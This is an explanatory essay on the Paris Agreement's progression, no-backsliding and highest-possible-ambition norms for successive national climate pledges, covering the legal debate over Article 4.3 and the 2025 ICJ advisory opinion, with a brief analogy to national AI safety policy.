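# Progression and no-backsliding norms for successive national pledges, in climate and AI policy

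## What successive national pledges are and what the progression clause says

In a pledge-and-review agreement, each state writes its own commitment, reports on how it carries that commitment out, and submits a new one after a fixed number of years. Governments agree on when pledges fall due, what information must come with them, and who examines the results, but they do not bargain over the content of each other's pledges. The largest working example is the Paris Agreement, the climate treaty that more than 190 countries adopted in December 2015. Every party (a state that has joined, or the European Union) files a climate pledge called a nationally determined contribution, or NDC, and renews it every five years.

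When states write their own pledges, a state can submit a weak one and then a weaker one five years later. To address this, the Paris negotiators agreed in Article 4.3 that each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the last, the wording that gives the norm of progression its name. Lawyers and governments still disagree about whether the norm is binding and whether it is effective.

### How self-set pledges came to carry an upward norm

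By contrast, the previous climate treaty with targets, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, itself set binding emission limits for 37 industrialised states and the European Union, averaging 5% below 1990 levels over the years 2008 to 2012. Werksman (2020), a lead negotiator for the European Union, recounts what followed in *Remarks on the International Legal Character of the Paris Agreement*. An attempt to bring the rest of the world's emitters into a new binding treaty collapsed in Copenhagen in 2009. From 2012 to 2020, developed countries had a second round of binding targets under Kyoto, while all other countries made voluntary pledges.

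Talks on a single regime for all countries began in Durban in 2011. Two years later, in Warsaw, governments had to choose a word for what each state would put forward. Many of them thought "commitments" sounded binding, so they settled on "contributions". Werksman says they chose that word because it meant nothing, and he thinks the choice made binding targets less likely and a binding treaty more likely. American politics also favored this outcome. The Obama administration did not expect a Republican-controlled Senate to consent to a new climate treaty, so it worked for an agreement the president could join on his own authority.

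Countries were allowed to set the content of their own pledges so that all of them would join, and the negotiators could already see how far the first pledges fell short. In the decision adopting the Paris Agreement, printed in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties on its twenty-first session* (2016), governments noted with concern that the pledges led to about 55 billion tonnes of emissions in 2030, when holding warming below 2°C required a reduction to 40 billion. (The UNFCCC is the 1992 framework convention on climate change, the parent treaty of both Kyoto and Paris.) Because a norm would cover the next pledge, governments could accept a weak first round without accepting it as permanent.

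Developing countries also had a narrower worry, that rich states would choose softer targets than their existing ones once they were out of Kyoto. Negotiators came to call the remedy "no backsliding". Brazil pushed for a broader version, in which all countries would move over time towards the more demanding kinds of target.

Voigt and Ferreira (2016) argued in *‘Dynamic Differentiation’* that when governments must apply the same standard of care to each new pledge, the repetition itself exerts an "international normative pull" and helps them learn what is feasible, so that cooperation grows without anyone imposing numerical targets. Both had taken part in the negotiations, Voigt as legal adviser to the Norwegian delegation and Ferreira as a negotiator for Brazil. They wrote before the treaty was in force, so they were predicting the effects of a process that had not yet been tried.

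### One turn of the cycle, 2015 to 2025

Governments filed their first pledges in 2015, before the Paris Agreement existed, and called them "intended" contributions. When a state joined the agreement, its intended contribution became its first nationally determined contribution (NDC) unless it decided otherwise. The agreement took effect on 4 November 2016. In 2018 the parties adopted most of the rulebook, the decisions on how reporting and accounting work.

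Some first pledges ran to 2025 and others to 2030. States with a 2025 target had to file a new pledge by 2020, whereas those with a 2030 target had only to "communicate or update" their existing one. Voigt, Sauter and colleagues (2025), in *The Legal Power of Highest Possible Ambition*, therefore treat the 2025 round as the first in which all parties had to file a successive pledge at the same time. Evidence of how the progression norm performs is thus limited to that full round and the partial one in 2020.

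Between pledges, each party must regularly submit an inventory of its emissions and the information others need to track its progress towards its pledge, mainly in a report every two years. Technical experts then review what it has sent. By late October 2026, 137 parties had filed at least one of these reports, according to *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), published by WAM, the Emirati state news agency.

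The next stage is the global stocktake, a review every five years of the parties' collective progress towards the treaty's goals. In the first one, which ended in December 2023, the parties concluded that they were not yet on track. They recognised that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting global emissions by 43% by 2030 and 60% by 2035, relative to 2019 levels. The stocktake does not judge individual countries. Expert reviewers of national reports check whether a state is carrying out its pledge, not whether the pledge was strong enough. There is also a compliance committee, but its mandate is "non-adversarial and non-punitive". No stage of the cycle ends in a ruling on whether a state's new pledge goes beyond its old one.

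New pledges were then due by 10 February 2025, at least nine months before that November's annual climate conference. Voigt and colleagues report that 24 of 195 parties met the deadline. By the end of September, the UN's registry held 64 new pledges from countries with about 30% of world emissions, according to IISD's *Ahead of COP 30, UNFCCC Publishes Synthesis of 64 NDCs* (2025). UNFCCC's *Message to parties and observers* listed 86 pledges from 113 parties in November. The two numbers differ because the European Union and its 27 member states file one pledge together. UNDP, the United Nations' development agency, counted 128 parties with new pledges at the end of the year, and by 31 August 2026 the number was 154. Most of the new targets are for 2035, according to IEA's *The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions* (2026). The next stocktake is in 2028, and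 the next pledges are due in 2030.

According to UN reports summarised by WAM, 90% of parties told the UN that the stocktake had informed their new pledges. This figure is self-reported, and a government can be "informed" by a finding that it then ignores. In August 2025 the American think tank C2ES suggested in *How The Global Stocktake Informs New National Climate Plans* that countries yet to file their pledges could still clearly show the connection to the stocktake.

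### The wording of the four provisions

The system rests on four provisions, and their verbs matter because in treaty drafting "shall" normally marks a duty and "should" a recommendation. The negotiators took this difference seriously enough to put the whole agreement at risk over it. Werksman recalls that in the final session, delegates found that a "should" about rich countries' targets had become a "shall". The United States objected, the French presidency took responsibility for what it called a clerical error, and "should" was restored before the agreement was adopted.

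Article 3 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* contains the general progression clause, which reads in English, "The efforts of all Parties will represent a progression over time". It covers adaptation, finance, technology, capacity-building and reporting as well as emission cuts. Because it refers to "all Parties", one can read it as a statement about the group, which would allow one member to slip while the rest advance.

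Under Article 4.2, every party "shall prepare, communicate and maintain" successive pledges that it "intends to achieve". Parties also "shall pursue domestic mitigation measures, with the aim of achieving the objectives" of those pledges. Mitigation here means cutting emissions or removing greenhouse gases from the air. Article 4.2 does not specify how large the pledges must be.

Article 4.3 addresses the size of "each Party's" pledge, so it applies to states individually. Each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the one the party has in place at the time, which the article calls its "then current" contribution, and will also reflect the party's "highest possible ambition". The article qualifies this by referring to countries' differing responsibilities, capabilities and circumstances, so the same percentage need not be right for both Norway and Niger. It gives no formula for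 measuring progression, and no one has the job of measuring it.

The verb in Article 4.3 is "will", which is weaker than "shall" and stronger than "should". Elsewhere in the agreement, parties "shall" file their pledges, while climate finance from rich countries "should" represent a progression beyond earlier efforts. Much of the legal argument about Article 4.3 is about how to interpret "will".

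Under Article 4.9, each party "shall communicate a nationally determined contribution every five years", and the outcomes of the global stocktake are to inform it. Without this requirement, Article 4.3 would have little effect, because a state could avoid filing a weaker pledge by never filing another.

### Three norms and one worked case

People often confuse three norms when they discuss Article 4.3. No-backsliding, which lawyers also call non-regression, means a new pledge may match the old one but not fall below it. Progression means the new pledge must go further than the old one. Highest possible ambition means the pledge must be the most the state can do in its circumstances, whatever it pledged before.

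A hypothetical state has pledged to cut its emissions by 30%, but could cut them by 50% if it used every measure open to it. It now files its next pledge, in which only the percentage can change. The gases and sectors covered stay the same, as does the baseline, which is the past or projected emissions level against which a percentage target is measured.

| New pledge | No-backsliding | Progression | Highest possible ambition |
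|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | fails | fails | fails |
| 30% | meets | fails | fails |
| 35% | meets | meets | fails |
| 50% | meets | meets | meets |

A government that added five points at every round, as in the 35% pledge, would satisfy progression each time but take four rounds, or twenty years, to reach 50%, even though 50% was feasible at the start. Progression requires each pledge to go further than the last but leaves the size of the increase almost entirely open. For this reason, Voigt and colleagues read the two halves of Article 4.3 together to mean that the increase from one pledge to the next should match the best effort the state can feasibly make.

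The norms in the table form a scale, with highest possible ambition at the top, only because this state can do more than it has pledged. Suppose a war or an economic collapse cut the most it could achieve to 28%. A pledge of 28% would then be its highest possible ambition but also a step backwards. Article 4.3 joins progression and highest possible ambition with "and", so on a literal reading no pledge from this state would comply. A lawyer would probably point to the words about national circumstances, but they do not obviously override "progression".

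The norms also differ in what an outsider needs to know to apply them. In principle, an outsider can check no-backsliding and progression by comparing two documents, provided the baseline hasn't changed. Checking highest possible ambition requires an estimate of what the state could have done. The example here assumed that figure was 50%, but in real cases it is disputed. It can also depend on foreign support, and many developing countries pledge one cut unconditionally and a deeper one if they receive that support. The UN's latest estimate is that current pledges would lower global emissions by 6% by 2035, or by 9% if countries also met their conditional targets (AFP, *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*, The Straits Times, 2026).

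### Duties of conduct and duties of result

Arguments about these provisions often involve two terms from international law, "obligation of conduct" and "obligation of result". An obligation of conduct requires a state to use all the means at its disposal to pursue a goal, and a state that does so commits no breach if it misses the goal. An obligation of result requires a state to bring about a particular outcome. The International Court of Justice distinguished the two in roughly this way in its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change.

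Filing a pledge every five years is an obligation of result, so a state that files nothing is in breach. The duty to pursue measures aimed at achieving the pledge is an obligation of conduct. A government that pledges 35%, does everything it can and reaches only 31% has not broken Article 4.2, but it would have if it had done nothing. Courts judge such cases by due diligence, which means they assess whether the state made the effort required of it. Both kinds of obligation are equally binding.

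Article 4.3 is hard to classify as an obligation of either result or conduct. Progression looks like a result, because anyone can check on the day of filing whether the new target is higher than the old one. Highest possible ambition looks more like conduct, because it concerns how hard a government tried when it chose the target.

### Three views of the norm, and the question for AI policy

Voigt and colleagues read Article 4.3 as a legal standard, so a government that pledges less than it could has failed in a duty. Others hold that the article states an expectation, so a government that falls short may face criticism but has broken no rule. Still others consider any one-way rule (one that permits change only in the stronger direction) harmful, because a state that may never lower a pledge has a reason to pledge little in the first place.

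The same disagreement matters for national AI safety policy, meaning the laws, orders, institutions and published plans a state uses to limit risks from advanced AI. Each state writes its own policy, as it does its climate pledge, and can loosen it while other states are relying on it. A progression duty would let each state keep writing its own rules while giving the others some assurance about the direction of change.

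Climate pledges have a common unit, tonnes of greenhouse gas, but AI safety has nothing comparable. If a government raises its compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which an AI model falls under a rule, the rule covers fewer models. This looks like a retreat, but it may give regulators time to examine the most capable models properly. Early rules in a young field may also be mistaken, and repealing one can look like backsliding to anyone comparing the two texts.

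## The view that progression is a legal standard

Lawyers who think Article 4.3 binds states base their argument on Article 4.2, under which every party "shall" prepare and file successive pledges. Almost nobody disputes that this is a duty. Article 4.3 then describes the pledge each party has to prepare, which must go beyond the last one and reflect the party's highest possible ambition. On this view, a state that files something weaker has not done what it agreed to do, and the word "will" in Article 4.3 doesn't have to create a duty by itself because Article 4.2 already creates one.

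Building contracts often use "shall" and "will" in the same way. The builder "shall" supply a roof and the roof "will" be watertight, and a customer would read the second clause as a requirement. The comparison overstates the case in one respect, because the building contract guarantees an outcome, whereas the lawyers who defend this reading of Article 4.3 do not claim that it does so.

Voigt and Ferreira made a similar argument in 2016. Voigt wrote on the subject again in 2025 with five co-authors, some of them climate scientists, and could by then cite an opinion of the International Court of Justice.

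### From "shall" to a standard of effort

Voigt and colleagues accept that the negotiators chose a weaker verb than "shall", and conclude from this that highest possible ambition is an obligation of conduct rather than of result. To prove a breach, a critic therefore has to show that the government set its number with less than the required care, not just that a bigger number was conceivable.

This standard could be empty if each government judged its own best effort. In response, Voigt and colleagues cite a 2024 advisory opinion of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which treated greenhouse gases as a form of marine pollution. The tribunal held that a state's best effort must be "determined objectively", based on factors such as the available science, the relevant international rules, the risk of harm and the urgency. It added that duties of this kind can be highly demanding.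 The tribunal was interpreting a different treaty, so applying its reasoning to Article 4.3 is an analogy, but a fairly close one because due diligence is a general concept in international law.

The argument also draws on how the parties behaved after 2015. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, interpreters begin with the ordinary meaning of a treaty's words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and also take account of what the parties later agreed and did. In the 2018 rulebook, the parties required every state to explain, when it files a pledge, how it has addressed progression and highest possible ambition. By 2024, 98% of parties had included some information on these points in their current pledges.

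That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A government can fill in a section on ambition while believing that the target is entirely its own choice, and Voigt and colleagues concede that states used such different metrics that it is hard to tell from their answers whether they met the standard. The rulebook requirement itself is better evidence, because it would be odd to make every state explain how it met a standard that none of them had to meet.

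Some governments have also stated the due diligence reading explicitly. In its written statement to the International Court of Justice, the European Union submitted that Article 4.3 creates a "substantive expectation" of best efforts, that "will" is stronger than "should", and that the result is an obligation of conduct. Colombia likewise based progression on due diligence. The EU's statement deserves some weight because this reading would also constrain the EU's own pledges. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, was more guarded in its 2022 report, writing only that the article "could be read to imply a due diligence standard".

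Mayer (2024), in *The ‘Highest Possible Ambition’ on Climate Change Mitigation as a Legal Standard*, argued for a milder version of the view, in which highest possible ambition can, in some circumstances, help to assess whether a state has complied with its due diligence obligations on cutting emissions. Voigt treats highest possible ambition as the standard of care a state owes when it writes its pledge, while Mayer treats it more as an aid for courts in applying a duty of care that the state owes anyway. The two versions might well lead to the same result in a lawsuit, since either would let a judge ask whether a government could have pledged more.

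### How progression and highest possible ambition combine

Progression requires the next pledge to go further than the last, and highest possible ambition determines how far it must go. Voigt and colleagues apply this to dates as well as percentages. They would fault a state that aims for net zero emissions by 2050 when it could reach that goal by 2040, or that lets its emissions peak later than necessary.

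A larger percentage is only one form of progression. A developing country whose pledge covers electricity and transport can add farming, or add methane to a pledge that counted only carbon dioxide. It can also move from a target for part of its economy to an absolute limit on emissions across the whole economy. This flexibility makes the norm fairer to countries with little capacity to measure or control their emissions, but it makes changes in a pledge harder to score, because a state can widen the coverage and lower the percentage at the same time.

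On this reading, governments must reassess what is "possible" every five years. Voigt and colleagues say that a government drafting a new pledge must compare the forecasts behind its old one with what happened. Solar panels cost less than half of what they did in 2015, and renewable energy has grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts predicted. A target that was a country's best effort in 2015 may now be easy to meet. As long as clean technology keeps getting cheaper, both norms call for stronger pledges.

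Pledges must also be "informed by" the outcome of the global stocktake, so Voigt and colleagues argue that a state may depart from the stocktake's conclusions but may not ignore them. A state that disregarded the main findings would, in their view, breach the expected standard of conduct.

Most developing countries have made some of their cuts conditional on foreign money, which makes their pledges an awkward case. Voigt and colleagues take the word "its" in "its highest possible ambition" to mean that the unconditional part of the pledge must already be the most the country can do alone, with the conditional part on top. On this view, a government could not keep its own offer low and put all of its ambition into the part that others would pay for.

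### What the International Court of Justice held

In July 2025 the Court gave its unanimous advisory opinion on states' climate obligations. The opinion does not by itself bind any state, but it is the most authoritative reading of Article 4.3. Several participants had argued that the content of a pledge is "self-defined" or left to each party's discretion, so the judges had to decide whether this was correct.

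In the United Nations text of the opinion, the Court starts from the duties to prepare, file and maintain pledges. It holds that a state does not satisfy Article 4 by doing these things as a formality, because what the pledge contains also counts towards compliance. Article 4.2 has no rule about content, but the judges observed that it doesn't give states unlimited freedom either, so they turned to Article 4.3 for a rule.

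The Court rejected the argument that the article only encourages progression. It held that the verb "will" is used "in a prescriptive sense", but described this as reflecting an "expectation", a word that opponents of this reading can cite. The Court also acknowledged that the treaty does not specify exactly what counts as a progression or as a state's highest possible ambition.

The Court nevertheless gave both terms some content. Progression "means that a party's NDCs must become more demanding over time". Highest possible ambition means that a pledge must be capable of making an "adequate contribution" to the temperature goal, which the Court took to be 1.5°C based on decisions the parties made in 2021 and 2023. In support, the judges cited the duty under customary law (the law that arises from states' general practice) to prevent significant harm to the environment. That duty requires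 due diligence, and the Court said it applies to setting climate pledges.

The Court also made a structural argument. Parties must provide information that makes their pledges clear and account for them in a way that allows comparison. The judges thought these requirements would be meaningless if states could pledge whatever they liked. This is probably the least convincing step in the opinion, because even if states had complete freedom, reporting would let other governments and the public see which pledges were weak.

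Having found that discretion is limited, the Court held that climate change is such a serious threat that the due diligence required is "stringent", and that each party "has to do its utmost" to make its pledge reflect its highest possible ambition. What a state must do depends on its historical emissions, level of development and national circumstances. The Court drew on its 2007 judgment in the Bosnian genocide case, where it had held that due diligence has to be assessed concretely and depends partly on a state's capacity to influence events. A poor country can therefore meet the standard with a smaller cut than a rich one, but it is not exempt.

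This is very close to what Voigt and Ferreira proposed in 2016. But the opinion leaves open two problems that affect how a court could use it.

One unsettled question is whether a state may lower its pledge if it can no longer do as much as before. The Court used the language of "utmost" effort for highest possible ambition. It did not qualify progression in this way, saying that pledges must become more demanding and repeating in its summary that states must adjust them in this direction every five years. Shmakova (2026), in *States’ Obligations in Relation to Nationally Determined Contributions under the Paris Agreement*, a paper from a Russian legal research centre, concludes from the negotiating history and the rulings of international courts that the treaty "generally prohibits" states from lowering their targets. "Generally" leaves room for exceptions, but the Court did not say what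 they would be. If progression is a matter of due diligence, a government whose economy has collapsed could defend a lower pledge by showing that it did all it could, but that would be no defence if progression is a required result. The Court linked progression to the customary duty of due diligence, which suggests the more lenient reading, but it did not settle the question.

The other problem is how to apply a collective standard to individual states. The Court held that all pledges, "when taken together", must be capable of achieving the temperature goal. But each government controls only its own pledge, and neither the treaty nor the opinion contains a formula for dividing up the work. A shortfall in the total, which the parties had recorded in 2023, suggests that some states have pledged too little, but it doesn't identify them. The Court also appears to assume that the total would be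 enough if every state did its utmost. If that were false, every state could meet its individual standard while the group failed the collective one.

### Indicators for testing a pledge

Applying the standard to a single country requires an estimate of what that country could have done. Voigt and colleagues try to make this manageable by requiring the state to show that it has assessed every option for cutting emissions reasonably open to it, and to explain why its target is the highest possible. An outside reviewer could then begin by asking for the government's own analysis, without needing an independent figure for the country's maximum. A government that had no analysis would fail at this first step.

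They group what a reviewer should look at into three indicators: the risk, the options and the timing.

The risk indicator covers how severe, foreseeable and urgent the harm is. In international law, the care a state owes rises with the harm it can foresee, and the IPCC's latest assessment found that serious climate risks set in at lower temperatures than the previous assessment had indicated. Voigt and colleagues infer that the standard has become stricter since 2015. They hold that the prospect of overshoot, meaning warming beyond 1.5°C, also strengthens the duty rather than releasing states from the target, because the world would then have to bring the temperature back down. In their view, scientific uncertainty does not excuse a weaker pledge either. These arguments make the standard stricter for every country, so they are of little help in deciding whether a particular country has met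 it.

The options indicator is more useful for that purpose. A reviewer would check whether the government considered all greenhouse gases and sectors, and whether it took account of falling costs. The reviewer would also compare the pledge with the IPCC's pathways for holding warming to 1.5°C, the source of the global cuts that the parties recognised in the stocktake. Voigt and colleagues call these pathways a strong indicator of what is possible, but the pathways give global figures, not national quotas.

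They add a test of credibility under the same heading. A government that means its pledge will put it into national law and provide for enforcement, for example through an independent authority or review by the courts. Because this test goes beyond the size of the target, one could object that it confuses how much a state promises with how well it keeps its promises. They answer that a target nobody can enforce is poor evidence of a state's best effort.

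For the timing indicator, a reviewer looks at when the cuts would happen. Greenhouse gases accumulate in the atmosphere, so a tonne saved in 2027 prevents more warming in the meantime than a tonne saved in 2034. Governments also find it easy to make promises that their successors will have to carry out. Voigt and colleagues want each pledge to include a path of short-, medium- and long-term measures, and the more of the effort a state puts off, the more it has to explain why it could not act sooner. They also expect pledges to be consistent with the long-term strategies states are asked to file separately.

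Zambia's provisional pledge in the 2025 round is a useful test of the limits of these indicators. Voigt and colleagues report that Zambia offered to cut its emissions to 25% below their 2010 level by 2030, or to 47% below with substantial international support.

The test of highest possible ambition applies to the 25%. Zambia would have to show that this was the most it could do unaided, and it would help to explain how outside support would make the other 22 points possible. It would be a mistake to mark the pledge down because 25% is less than the 43% cut by 2030 in the IPCC pathways. The 43% is a global average measured from 2019, while Zambia counts from 2010 and is a developing country, from which the Court would expect less. For progression, a reviewer would compare the 25% with Zambia's previous unconditional target and check that the baseline and coverage were the same. The headline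 numbers alone can't settle either test, so the Zambian government should be able to produce supporting evidence, starting with its assessment of the options.

In 2025 a team led from Imperial College London, including Voigt's co-author Rogelj, tried to supply a more systematic test. Its framework for assessing whether pledges meet the "highest possible ambition" requirement was published in *Environmental Research Letters*. Morgan and Taylor write in *COP30*, the university's announcement of the work, that there had been so little guidance in the ten years since Paris that governments could claim ambition without offering evidence for it.

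*The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), by the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, compares fourteen 2035 pledges with each country's own net zero target and with the cuts allocated to it under various ways of sharing the global effort. Some of these allocations are based on cost and others on fairness. Eight pledges were in line with the country's net zero target, but only five were in line with any of the allocations for 1.5°C. Almost all were in line with at least one allocation for the looser goal of probably staying below 2°C.

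The net zero comparison is better evidence for a lawyer than the 1.5°C result, because it needs no theory of fairness. Nine of the fourteen pledges failed the 1.5°C test under every method tried, but those methods measure a country's fair share, which can differ from its highest possible effort. A rich country with large past emissions might have a fair share larger than it could physically cut at home by 2035, while a poor country might be able to do more than its fair share. PBL also describes its set of methods as limited. A government that has announced a net zero date has publicly indicated that it considers the path there possible. If it then files a 2035 target that is off that path, as six of the fourteen did, it has to explain why that target is the best it can manage.

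### Who has relied on the opinion since

Lawyers who sue governments are the most eager to use the Court's reading. In February 2026 a coalition of campaign groups published litigation notes by Avila, Campos and colleagues (2026) on the Court's opinion. Avila and colleagues distinguish "ambition gap" cases, in which claimants say that a government's target is too weak, from "implementation gap" cases, in which they say that the government is not carrying its target out. Many national targets are based on Paris pledges or reflected in them, and claimants often rely on international law, directly or indirectly, to show what their government owes them. Avila and colleagues want national judges to apply the Court's holdings that the content of a pledge is subject to legal standards, that pledges must become more demanding, and that each state must do its utmost.

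Some of these holdings would be easier to use in court than others. A claimant whose government has lowered its target could show a judge the two pledges and cite the passage on progression. Campaigners in Mexico went to court over a weakened pledge years before the opinion. If a government has raised its target by too little, progression does not help the claimant, who would have to prove what the country could have achieved, probably with expert witnesses on both sides. The indicators would be most useful in this second kind of case, where the law is also least settled.

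Avila and colleagues write that the opinion has been "quietly and pervasively taken up" in climate litigation. They are well placed to know, but they are also advocates who want judges to see the opinion as influential, and quiet uptake is hard for anyone else to check. Their claim is also about the opinion as a whole, and a judge may cite it on human rights or the 1.5°C goal without adopting anything it says about progression.

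Governments have given the opinion a mixed reception. Shmakova found that the decisions of the November 2025 climate conference neither cite the opinion nor use similar wording. The Arab Group, a bloc of negotiating states, blocked attempts to cite it in decisions on the fund for climate damage. The conference also discussed the many pledges that were still missing, but reached no substantive decision about them. Vanuatu, which had led the campaign for the opinion, then proposed a UN General Assembly resolution supporting it. The resolution passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, despite strong opposition from some states, including pressure from the United States.

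The vote shows broad political support for the Court's work. It is much weaker evidence that 141 governments accept a duty to make each pledge as strong as they can, because a state can vote for the whole opinion without intending to apply a particular paragraph to its own target. Stronger evidence would be a government raising a draft pledge and citing the opinion as its reason. Writing for the Carnegie Endowment nine months after the opinion, Tabak (2026) judged in *What Impact for the ICJ’s Ambitious Climate Case* that concrete policy advances had been limited. Most states had prepared their 2035 pledges before the opinion appeared or within a few months of it, so the pledges due in 2030 will be the first that governments have had a full cycle to write in light of the Court's reading.

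No treaty body will check those pledges against the standard. The Oxford lawyer Rajamani calls the Court's reading of the mitigation duties "robust", but thinks that national determination remains dominant and could dilute the reading's effect in practice.

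## The view that progression is an expectation and not a duty

Some lawyers who want stronger climate pledges still doubt that Article 4.3 obliges states to make them. Rajamani, in *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, concludes that governments expect each other's pledges to progress but have not bound themselves to it. She criticises the Court's reasoning even though it favoured Vanuatu, which she served as outside counsel in the proceedings. She also watched negotiators write the text in Paris in 2015, as a member of the UN secretariat's drafting and advisory team.

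### How Article 4 uses its verbs

Article 4 has nineteen numbered paragraphs. Rajamani counts eleven that use "shall", three that use "should", two that use "may" and one that uses "can". Three use "will", and one of those also uses "shall". Negotiators had nearly lost the agreement over one misplaced "shall", so she assumes they chose each verb deliberately.

Elsewhere in Article 4, the parties recognise that emissions "will" take longer to peak in developing countries, and that more support "will" allow those countries to aim higher. Both are predictions and require nothing of governments. Rajamani accepts that Article 4.3 is more than a prediction, because governments that write "will represent a progression" are also telling each other that they count on it. But she thinks reading "will" as a command in this one paragraph would be inconsistent with the rest of Article 4. She reads the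 clause as a prediction with "a strong normative expectation" attached.

The negotiating record supports Rajamani's view better than the word count does. In *The 2015 Paris Agreement* (2016), written a few months after the conference, she reported that negotiators considered and rejected "shall" for Article 4.3. She then called the clause a "soft obligation" and took "will" to imply a promise to perform. In 2026 she wrote that states are not obliged to progress at all. Her earlier wording leaves little difference between an expectation and a duty, since a treaty promise to perform is close to what most people would call a duty.

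Her comparison with the other two uses of "will" is also weaker than it first appears. Both follow the word "recognizing", where the parties are noting a fact, whereas Article 4.3 is a free-standing sentence about what each party's pledge will be. The closest parallel is the general progression clause in Article 3, and its "will" is open to the same dispute. On climate finance, the negotiators wrote that efforts "should" represent a progression, so they had a weaker word available and did not use it for pledges. The text fits a reading between a recommendation and a duty, which is roughly Rajamani's position, and gives little support for treating "will" as "shall".

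### Whether Article 4.2 can carry the duty

Lawyers who defend the duty reply that it doesn't have to rest on "will", because Article 4.2 already contains "shall". Rajamani answers that the "shall" in the first sentence of Article 4.2 applies to a procedure.

The Court's reasoning began with the 1992 framework convention, which requires developed countries to adopt national policies on emissions and take corresponding measures. It held that a state cannot discharge this duty as a mere formality, because the policies must be able to achieve the required goal. It then applied the same reasoning to the Paris Agreement and held that filing a pledge as a formality is not enough either. But the 1992 duty concerns the substance of a state's policies, while the first sentence of Article 4.2 requires a state to prepare, file and maintain a pledge. A state that has done those things has produced the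 required result, whatever the pledge contains. Rajamani calls the Court's extension "a bit more of a stretch".

She thinks the judges robustly defended their finding that pledges must meet standards of content, drawing on climate science, the duty to prevent harm and the rulings of other courts. She disputes only that governments agreed to this when they wrote Article 4.3. Governments' later decisions contain support for both positions. The Court relied on a paragraph of the 2023 stocktake decision that encourages targets aligned with 1.5°C, but the same paragraph "reaffirms the nationally determined nature" of pledges.

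If a treaty binds states only to what they consented to, the rejection of "shall" nearly settles the question. The Court instead read the Paris Agreement together with the rest of international law, and under the Vienna Convention the drafting history is only a supplementary aid to interpretation. A lawyer can therefore accept all of Rajamani's account of the negotiations and still agree with the Court.

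### Mayer's standard without a separate duty

Mayer agrees that Article 4.3 creates no obligation on its own, and cites its verb as the reason. Mayer's milder version of the legal standard rests on duties that states already have under the 1992 convention and customary law, and often under their own human rights or tort law. These duties require an adequate effort without specifying how much is adequate, so a judge needs a measure, which Mayer would take from Article 4.3. On this view, a state that files a weak pledge may breach the 1992 convention but cannot breach Article 4.3.

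Other sceptics go further. Mayer quotes the lawyer Alexander Zahar's view that "whichever ambition a State decides for itself is its highest possible ambition", which would leave an outsider nothing to check. Mayer objects that interpreters should prefer a reading that gives words some effect over one that gives them none. He also disagrees with Voigt and Ferreira, who he thinks turned the standard into a question of what the temperature goal requires. Negotiators had considered and rejected dividing a global emissions budget among all the parties, and the ordinary meaning of "possible" points to what a state can do.

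Mayer also asks how, under Article 4.3, a state could go beyond a pledge that was already the highest possible, unless circumstances had improved. He resolves this by applying "highest possible ambition" to effort and "progression" to accumulated results. A state that keeps making the same best effort will keep moving towards a low-emission economy, so its results progress even though it tries no harder. Because a cold winter might set it back for a year, he would judge progression on a trend over several years, and perhaps on how far emissions fall below a business-as-usual projection, a forecast of emissions without new policy.

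This reading makes the two halves of the article compatible, but it makes progression harder to check. Progression was supposed to be the norm that an outsider could check by comparing two documents. On Mayer's version, the outsider also needs several years of data and a forecast that everyone trusts.

### What governments told the Court

Rajamani cites the written statements of China and the United States as evidence that the major emitters are highly protective of national determination. China told the Court that nationally determined action is "the principal approach" to climate change. The United States argued that because almost all states had chosen this approach for cutting emissions, the Court should regard it as reasonable or appropriate. Neither state discusses the word "will" in these passages. The passages support the expectation view indirectly, by showing that the two largest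 emitters thought the Paris Agreement left the level of effort to each government.

The European Union's statement supports the duty view less clearly than its reference to an obligation of conduct suggests, because it also uses the phrase "substantive expectation," which Rajamani could adopt without changing her position.

Burri (2025), in *The ICJ's Opinion on Climate Change*, coded the submissions of all 98 states and 13 organisations that took part. About 80% favoured a broad approach to three questions: whether general international law applies alongside the climate treaties, whether the duty to prevent harm covers the climate, and whether states bear ordinary legal responsibility for violations. About 12% were opposed. The Court sided with the majority, but the states in the minority contain about half the world's population. Burri did not code views on Article 4.3, so these figures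 don't measure how many governments regard progression as a duty. They do suggest that the governments of a large part of the world's population would resist the broad reading of climate law from which the Court derived its standards.

Daniel Bodansky and Susan Biniaz, who was for many years the US State Department's lead climate lawyer, ask in the title of their September 2025 essay whether the opinion throws "a wrench into the negotiator's toolbox" of techniques for solving diplomatic problems. Their worry about future negotiations could apply to the word "will" in Article 4.3. A government that refuses "shall" and a government that refuses "should" can both sign a text that says "will". If judges later read "will" as prescriptive, the first government will have accepted the duty it refused, and next time it may insist on "should" or an express disclaimer.

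Burri similarly suggests that states "may think twice" before endorsing a scientific consensus in a conference decision again, because the Court treated decisions on 1.5°C as agreements about the treaty's meaning. Some sign of such caution appeared in November 2026, when the Arab Group, Russia and the Like-Minded Developing Countries, a bloc that includes China and India, opposed references to the Court's opinion in a draft conference decision, according to Down To Earth's *COP31*. But several of these governments had resisted outside constraints on their pledges for years, so the opinion may have given them something new to oppose without changing their behaviour much.

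### Following a weaker pledge through the Paris process

The best practical evidence for the expectation view comes from the procedures for reviewing pledges. Suppose the hypothetical state with a 30% pledge now files a 25% pledge with the same baseline and coverage.

Under the rulebook, the state with the 25% pledge starts by explaining how "the Party considers" its pledge to be fair and ambitious. The state writes this account itself, chooses the indicators in it, and has to supply each item only "as applicable" to the kind of pledge it has made. Mayer reviewed the pledges and national reports and found that no party had any difficulty concluding that its own pledge was its highest possible ambition. Some gave a rudimentary justification, such as a reference to national circumstances, and the state with the 25% pledge can do the same.

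The state then submits progress reports every two years. Technical experts check these for clarity and consistency, and they can query the emissions data or ask how the state is tracking its target. But under the rulebook they "shall not" make political judgments or review the "adequacy or appropriateness" of the pledge. Governments had declined to use "shall", their strongest verb, for progression itself, but they used it here to forbid a judgment on the pledge's content.

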